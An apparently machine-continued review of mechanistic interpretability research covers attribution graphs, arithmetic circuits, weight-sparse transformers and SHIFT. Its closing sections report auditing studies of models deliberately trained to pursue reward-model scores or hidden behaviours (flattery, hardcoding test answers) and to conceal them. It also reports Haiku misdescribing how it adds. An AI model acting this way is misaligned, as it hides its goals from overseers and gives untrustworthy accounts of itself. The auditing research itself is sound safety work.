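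The researchers first suppressed the candidate words at the line break or injected others, which strongly changed the probabilities of the final word. They then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. This affected the final word only at the line break. A feature that simply promotes its word wherever it is active should also have worked at other positions.

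If the model writes towards a chosen word, the middle of the line should depend on that word too. A separate graph for "like" showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a word that fit the ending "habit". When they let the model rewrite the whole line after an intervention, the sentence structure also changed to lead up to the new ending.

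To test this more broadly, they injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

That line makes sense, but it no longer rhymes. The 25-poem test therefore supports the claim that these features determine the ending, but not the claim about how the model finds a rhyme. The evidence for that second claim comes mainly from the carrot poem. The scoring may also have been looser than described, because one of the successful "rabbit" examples ends in "hare".

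The 70% does not estimate how often Haiku plans. Ameisen and colleagues say that injected features often need activations well above their usual level to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

Even so, the account goes beyond localization. Ordinary patching could have shown that the line break matters for the last word, but the graph also suggested what the activity there represents, which led to predictions about the words in between. "Planning" is a reasonable name for the mechanism if it means only that the model represents candidate endings in advance and that changing the preferred one changes the words leading up to it.

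### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers could check their labels more thoroughly for two-digit addition, because they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. This exposed mistakes, such as a feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" based on examples in ordinary text, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

For "36+59=", the graph shows several parallel routes. One finds the last digit using features for numbers ending in 6 and 9, which activate the combined 6-and-9 feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum, for example by combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

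Ameisen and colleagues call the 6-and-9 feature a lookup-table feature and explain why the transcoder needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold, here taken as zero. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every sum equal to 5, with p(a) as the input from the first number and q(b) as the input from the second. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

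The feature should be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so the totals for both must be positive. At least one of the totals for 1+3 and 2+4 must then be positive too, which would activate the feature for the wrong sum. The feature therefore can't detect the sum directly from the separate numbers.

Interventions mostly supported the view that the routes are separate. Suppressing the last-digit features disrupted that route but left the size estimate largely intact, and suppressing the size features did the reverse. The exact answers were harder to predict. Without the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, removing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91.

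Lindsey and colleagues also found the 6-and-9 feature active in text that contains no sums, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku predicted the year 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. This is stronger evidence of the feature's role than success on another two-digit sum.

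When asked how it got 95, Haiku gave the method taught in school (add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens), which does not match the graph.

### A bag of heuristics or a helix

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explain addition differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They used patching to find circuits for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle or late MLP block were enough to keep faithfulness high.

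Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and promotes numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of 158, as do other neurons with unrelated rules. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules, counting a match if the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm.

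Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They describe a number a by nine values, consisting of a itself and, for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100,

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

Each pair works like a clock hand that completes a turn every T numbers. Together with the steadily increasing a, the circles form a generalized helix. On the clock with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position for numbers ending in 5.

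In GPT-J, the researchers propose that attention heads move the helices for both numbers to the last token, MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number and patched in the helix version of the original number's vector. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a nine-dimensional compression made with principal component analysis. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

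Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both papers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Differences between tasks may explain some of it. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to explain all four operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important to each one were unique to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on addition. In their tests, the helix did worse than the standard compression on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

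The accounts also partly describe different levels, since the helix is a claim about how the model represents numbers and the heuristics are claims about when neurons respond. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could do so by using the part of the helix that repeats every 10 numbers. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as combinations of such periodic waves. But other features in Haiku, such as one that promotes numbers starting with 95, don't fit this description, so the helix is probably not a complete explanation.

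Accounts of the steps in addition still conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that GPT-J first constructs the sum as a helix and then reads it out, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent rules. Haiku's graph lies between these accounts because it consists of heuristics that build on each other in a definite order. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics".

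Results from Haiku can't establish how GPT-J adds. A direct test would be to remove the helix for the sum from GPT-J after block 18 and check whether the heuristic neurons in later blocks still follow their rules. If they do, they don't depend on the helix, but if they stop, the two accounts may describe successive parts of one mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from these successes, and they call them existence proofs, meaning that each mechanism operates in at least some contexts. They say that even in these cases the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

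When the method fails, it is often because it takes attention patterns as given. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", so the next word should be "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended there. An induction circuit explains exactly this, so on such prompts attribution graphs reveal less than the older circuit analysis. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from a list of years for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not explain how the model identified the right option.

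Error nodes can also hide the cause of a behavior. When Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, the researchers could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The graphs normally include only active features, but inactive features can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without a suitable comparison, they have no good way to find the relevant inactive features among millions.

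Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. Two graphs may therefore share a mechanism even if they have few features in common, which makes it hard to tell how far an explanation generalises.

Because the researchers selected successful cases, they may have found convincing stories by looking for them. Lindsey and colleagues answer that they chose labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. This is a useful safeguard, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they typically tried interventions over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They also usually changed whole groups of features, which tests the broad outline of a graph but not its individual edges.

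Lindsey and colleagues believe the graphs revealed something that researchers could not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement because they neither registered their predictions in advance nor ran a blind comparison. The poem is their best evidence, since the graph led them to abandon their first hypothesis.

Hu and colleagues' objection that sparse features are not the only way to divide up a model also applies to these graphs. Lindsey and colleagues largely accept this. They call their method a stepping stone and expect better units to replace cross-layer transcoders. They defend the current units on the grounds that these lead to hypotheses that hold up when tested on the original model.

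### Open tools and graphs made of neurons

Outside researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiments directly, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which Lindsey and Ameisen co-wrote, presents a library for applying the method to open models. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the software computes and displays attribution graphs, and lets users change features to test them. People can also use the library through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

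The software needs trained transcoders, and training them can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 chip would take about 210 hours for a two-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a nine-billion-parameter model.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether this extra training is necessary. It traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, which avoids reconstruction errors. Earlier comparisons often used the output of the MLP block, after its last matrix mixes the neurons. Using the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With relevance patching as the attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, similar to circuits made of sparse autoencoder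 features.

They also repeated one of the Haiku case studies. Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the categories in the Haiku study. For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activity changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

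This is good evidence that a similar two-step mechanism exists in another model, and that researchers can find it without a transcoder. The match between the groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers knew the original categories when they picked 23 neurons out of 257. A test on 50 such questions is more convincing, because changing one neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

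Arora and colleagues also criticise the evaluation of cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders outperformed neurons on every measure, but only after setting weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that a fairer baseline would trace all the neurons with the same gradient-based method. The original paper partly answers this by saying that neurons can also give useful insights, and that transcoders are worth the resources they require because they make circuits simpler and easier to interpret.

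The new results don't refute that defence. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, and they concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Li and Subramani's finding that few neurons recur across examples of a task suggests that researchers may also have to interpret many neurons afresh for each prompt. A fair comparison would use both kinds of unit on the same model and prompts, and measure how long people take to explain the behaviour and how often their explanations predict it correctly.

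## Predicting failures from circuits in weight-sparse models

Transcoders and neuron tracing are both applied to models that are already trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead changed the training so that the model's own neurons would have few enough connections to follow by hand. They also used a circuit to predict mistakes that the model then made, which researchers have rarely done.

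### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every channel (entry) of the residual stream vector. Many researchers suspect that dense models use these connections to spread each concept over many neurons and involve each neuron in many concepts.

Gao and colleagues make this harder by limiting the number of nonzero weights. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. If a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.05 and may keep two, it keeps 0.9 and −0.6. The next step can change all four, so a weight that was set to zero can be kept later if it grows large enough. They tighten the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

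The models learned from Python code written by versions of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues devised 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. The units of their circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is one neuron, one channel inside a head, or one residual channel that a block reads or writes, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

To find the circuit for a task, they proceed as follows:

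1. Give every node a switch. When the switch is off, the node outputs its average over the pretraining text.
2. Use gradient descent to set the switches so as to minimise task loss + c × number of nodes kept, where c sets the price of a node.
3. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15.
4. Rescale and shift the circuit's final logits, because pruning often leaves its probabilities badly calibrated.

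The loss is the average of −ln(probability of the right token), so 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted its training text about equally well. This match matters because a weaker model might have simpler circuits only because it does less. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Removing the circuits from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the tasks.

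A small circuit still needs an explanation. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each.

### Closing a quotation

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. In this task, the opening mark and the bracket before it form one token, as in print("hello"). The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works like this:

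1. The token's embedding records in the residual stream which kind of mark it contains.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read this record. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value.
4. At the last token, the head's query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the position where the detector is active, which is the opening mark.
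5. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value promotes the double mark and a negative value promotes the single one.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes these edges as sufficient and necessary for the task. To test a detail of the explanation, Gao and colleagues also fixed the query at a constant value throughout the pretraining text. This raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as zero ablation did. The query is therefore nearly constant on ordinary code too.

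The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Some of the circuit's nodes do not have a single meaning on ordinary code, so they may also serve other functions.

### Estimating how deeply a list is nested

A flat list such as [1, 2] ends with one closing bracket, while a list of lists ends with two in a row. To choose between these endings, the model needs to know whether it is inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" of the following account:

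1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels.
2. A value channel in a layer 2 head adds these up, so it is active at each opening bracket.
3. This head's queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so it spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Its output is therefore an average, which serves as the depth signal:

depth signal ∝ opening brackets so far / tokens so far

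4. A head in layer 4 uses the depth signal as its query. The head also has an attention sink, which lets it attend to nothing. At low depth the sink takes nearly all the attention. At high depth the head attends to the text and promotes the double closing bracket.

Gao and colleagues used both pruning and manual edits to reach the simplified diagram of this circuit, which has seven nodes and four edges. By hand, they removed some components, including attention in layer 3 that seemed to amplify the depth signal, and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide other functions. To check, they replaced the layer 3 contribution with a multiple of the layer 2 signal. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so most of the layer 3 contribution was redundant.

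### What should fool the model

The average is a poor measure of depth because it depends on everything that came before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes two closing brackets when the share of opening brackets exceeds 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.10, and a nested list with three in 12 gives 0.25, so the model gets both right. If a five-token comment containing two stray opening brackets comes before the flat list, the share rises to 3/15 = 0.20 and the model would wrongly write two closing brackets. If the nested list runs to 60 tokens with the same three opening brackets, the share falls to 0.05 and the model would wrongly write one.

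Both failures occurred. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list twice, and the unpruned model closed long nested lists only once. The errors on long lists closely tracked the fall in the depth signal. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

These failures are stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score because the search did not select for them. Pruning keeps whatever nodes give a low loss on the task, so a good score on similar prompts is close to guaranteed, but it did not ensure that the full model would fail on long lists. The prediction also depends on what the layer 2 head does, not just on whether it is in the circuit. If the head counted brackets exactly, the same nodes could score equally well on short lists, but length would not matter.

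That rival account shows that the two failures are not equally informative:

| Input | If the model averages | If it counts unclosed brackets exactly | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list after stray opening brackets | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Long nested list | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Flat list after many short, finished lists | Wrong | Right | None |

Suppose an error on a long list is 90% likely if the model averages and 10% likely if it counts exactly. Observing the error then multiplies the odds in favour of averaging by nine. The stray brackets cause errors in both kinds of model, so that failure barely changes the odds. The last row is a further prediction of the published account, which has no step that subtracts closing brackets.

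Long lists might also cause errors for an unrelated reason, such as their rarity in the training code. In the sparse model, the link between the errors and the depth signal counts against this. A more direct test would be to keep the long list and raise the depth signal artificially, which should restore the right answer if the weak signal causes the errors. For the dense models, Gao and colleagues report the failure but no depth signal, so other explanations remain more plausible there than in the sparse model.

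The case would be stronger if the researchers had written down their predictions before testing them, including the list lengths at which the answer should change and inputs that should not cause errors. They do not report how many predictions they tried, so readers cannot tell whether some failed. A competent programmer might also have tried both attacks without seeing the circuit.

### Predictions about thousands of weights

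Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated a narrower kind of prediction. For each nonzero weight they sampled, a language model saw the text where removing the weight changed the predictions most, and wrote a short program describing when the weight matters. The researchers tested the program on new text by removing the weight and restoring it only where the program said it mattered:

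recovery = 1 − (loss increase that remains / loss increase with the weight removed everywhere)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only at the predicted positions reduces that increase to 0.002. Recovery is then 80%. The weight was also restored at all the other positions, which should recover little if the prediction is right. Programs that applied to more than half of all positions were rejected.

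About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably on new text. In a sparse model trained on simple stories, the share was 9.6%, compared with 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. These are many testable predictions, but they concern when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Small circuits that predict the wrong behaviour

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports a replication in two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, but some of the circuits did things the full model does not.

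One test used a nonsense task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to output "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. So pruning can assemble a working mechanism out of parts that the model does not use that way. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, while in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name.

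The most relevant test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can get the right pronoun here by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so the two rules always agreed. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender. A researcher who trusted such a circuit would have wrongly predicted that the full model would usually fail on these sentences.

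The post used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits in these models, but acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. The post criticizes the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The criticism therefore applies more to the 16-fold size comparison, which depends entirely on pruned circuits, than to the long-list failure, which occurred in an unpruned model. A commenter on the post suggests a harder test in which an adversary chooses which of the excluded nodes to ablate to make the circuit fail. This should expose circuits that work only because several harmful ablations cancel out.

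Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, resampling ablation was much harder for the circuits to withstand than mean ablation. But their mean ablation averages activations over all the pretraining text, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay about the project, rightly calls this a stricter test than averaging over sentences from the same task. The essay also says that neurons picked at random are far less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

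Redundancy also remains a problem. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examines circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Circuits of 20 neurons each reproduced the model's probability for the right word almost exactly on average. Removing a circuit typically cut that probability to about 12% of its original value, but on some prompts much of it remained, presumably because other paths through the model led to the same word.

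### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers efficiently, but they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They rule out training the most capable models this way but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

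To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention or MLP block, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other finishes, when their predictions differ from the dense model's.

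One test used a sparse and a dense model, each with four layers, and gave them a string opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers moved the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single mark, translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. The results suggest that the dense model represents the same distinctions, but it could compute them by different steps.

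In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in formal proofs. The dense version and one with 75% of its weights at zero had little overlap in connections, sometimes close to the level expected by chance. The overlap in important heads looked high, but it dropped sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. A sparse model's connections are therefore not a reliable guide to a dense model's, though this does not establish that the mechanisms differ, because different connections can carry out the same computation, as the copying circuits in Pythia did.

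Other researchers try to make existing models sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training to reduce attention between tokens gave circuits with up to four times fewer heads. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each of a model's weight matrices as a product of two sparse matrices, without further training of the model. In GPT-2 and several Qwen models, their circuits needed fewer edges than transcoder circuits to reach the same scores on tests that keep or remove the circuit. Those scores don't show whether the smaller circuits also predict new failures.

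Removing weights from a trained model may not shrink its circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), trained image models had slightly larger circuits after 70% of their weights were removed, under both mean and resampling ablation. The advantage Gao and colleagues found may therefore depend on the model learning its task under the sparsity constraint.

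## Comparing results with and without an interpretability tool

Researchers used the circuit for nested lists to predict correctly when a model fails, but a programmer might have found the same failures by typing in long lists. To find out what a tool adds, researchers have to compare it with an easier way of doing the same job, or compare people with and without the tool. Samuel Marks helped lead two projects that come close to making such a comparison. One used a circuit to repair a biased classifier, and the other challenged teams of researchers to uncover a model's hidden objective.

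### Circuits made of sparse features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. Each node in their circuits is either an autoencoder feature or, as in attribution graphs, an error node for what an autoencoder fails to reproduce. The autoencoders failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variance.

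A node matters if patching it changes the model's choice between two answers. For example, giving a feature on "The teacher" the value it has on "The teachers" might shift the prediction from "is" towards "are". Marks and colleagues estimate these effects from averaged gradients, as EAP-IG does for edges. They keep every node whose effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value, then select edges in a similar way.

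On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes (features and error nodes together) explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. This comparison favours the features, because a single error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

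### Removing gender cues from a classifier

They then used such a circuit to change what a classifier had learned. Its task was to tell professors from nurses based on short professional biographies. In the training set, every professor was male and every nurse female, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

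The procedure, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's correct answers on the training data.
2. Read example texts for each feature in the circuit and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

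Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table shows accuracy on the test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
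| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Of the methods compared with SHIFT in the table, only concept bottleneck probing also needs no labels separating gender from profession. It classifies a text by how closely the model's representation matches a list of concepts. SHIFT did better, and with further training it came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing those that most affected gender accuracy on the test set. Marks and colleagues also tried the procedure on neurons,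 but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

This is good evidence that readable features can help someone repair a classifier. It is weaker evidence that the circuit helps, because step 3 deletes features without using the edges between them. The people judging the features also knew that gender was the unintended signal, since they had built the training set around it. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove signals that nobody has identified in advance, and testing that would require hiding the bias from the judges. The comparison also omits a very simple alternative, deleting pronouns and first names from the biographies before training.

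### Later versions of SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing autoencoders:

score = (accuracy after removing features − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

With the values in the table above, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 86% for SHIFT without further training and 69% for concept bottleneck probing.

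The original experiment used autoencoders throughout the model. Karvonen and colleagues used newer types of autoencoder and got good results from just one, connected directly to the classifier, so tracing a circuit through the model seems unnecessary for this task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) kept the circuit but used autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, and reports a further 1.7% increase in profession accuracy.

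Karvonen and colleagues also replaced the human judge with a language model. Scores with and without the model's filtering correlated at 0.81, and the team recommends a faster version that needs no judge. This version uses gender labels to help pick features, the kind of information SHIFT was meant to work without. Nobody has to understand a feature to get a high score, though the score may still be a good way to rank autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists it as one of six quality metrics in SAEBench, a benchmark for autoencoders.

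Karvonen and colleagues say they were not trying to improve on existing methods for erasing a concept from a model's activations. A literature search found no direct comparison of SHIFT with those methods. Such a comparison would need care, because many of them require labelled examples that break the correlation between gender and profession.

Results on related tasks are discouraging. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had expected classifiers built on a few sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that these classifiers mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. The paper mentions one partial exception, a study in which sparse features seemed better for detecting personal information, though not when the text was only in English.

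### The auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether researchers could discover a model's secret goal. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the study through interviews with Marks and his colleague Evan Hubinger. Their team invented 52 biases and taught a version of Claude that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, have them. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it belongs. The team then trained Claude to pursue high scores from reward models and to hide this goal when asked about it.

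Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

Several tools seem to have helped. Sparse autoencoders revealed features that were active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even on harmless questions. Another technique made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks explained that the model had learned to keep the objective secret only when acting as the assistant, so its simulated users sometimes revealed it. Nanda and colleagues note as a weakness that the data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

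The game's design would suit a study of circuits, although the game did not test circuit discovery. The organisers knew the right answer and the investigators did not, so a plausible but wrong explanation would have counted as a failure. One team worked without the extra access, which gives some idea of what the others gained from it.

One game can't show which tool led to success, because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only prompts.

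Researchers later repeated the game with AI agents instead of people. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post, reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic has also released an open version of the target model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, so outside researchers can run their own comparisons.

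### Adding one tool at a time

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained each version not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods.

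An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. Every set let the agent chat with the model, and most included one additional tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
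| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools don't look inside the model. Without the second model's help, they were no better than ordinary chat, because the agent used them badly or not at all. The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

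Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in particular cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy. Forcing the first words of the model's reply revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Another model faked solutions by hardcoding the test answers. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

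Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can reveal relevant evidence without improving the investigation. The gap limits what we can conclude about interpretability from the success rates, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a better investigator might have made better use of the same features. They expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But the result means that someone who wants to show a tool is useful should test it with its intended user.

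In a second study from 2026, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked agents for predictions instead of a diagnosis. They collected unexpected behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to see which changes affected those behaviours. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the outcomes of these edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

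### Do circuits help people predict a model?

Barez and colleagues propose testing an explanation by showing it to only one of two groups, then asking both to predict the model's behaviour. This kind of test has a long history outside circuit research. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the idea, called simulatability, and distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people predict the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, output and explanation, and predict what happens when the input changes. The counterfactual version is closer to what a circuit should let people do.

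A literature search found no controlled study in which people who saw a circuit predicted a model's behaviour better than people who didn't. The closest recent work concerns other kinds of explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests how well people and language models predict a model's behaviour when given its own account of its reasoning. But that account may not match the mechanism. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, although it had used a different one.

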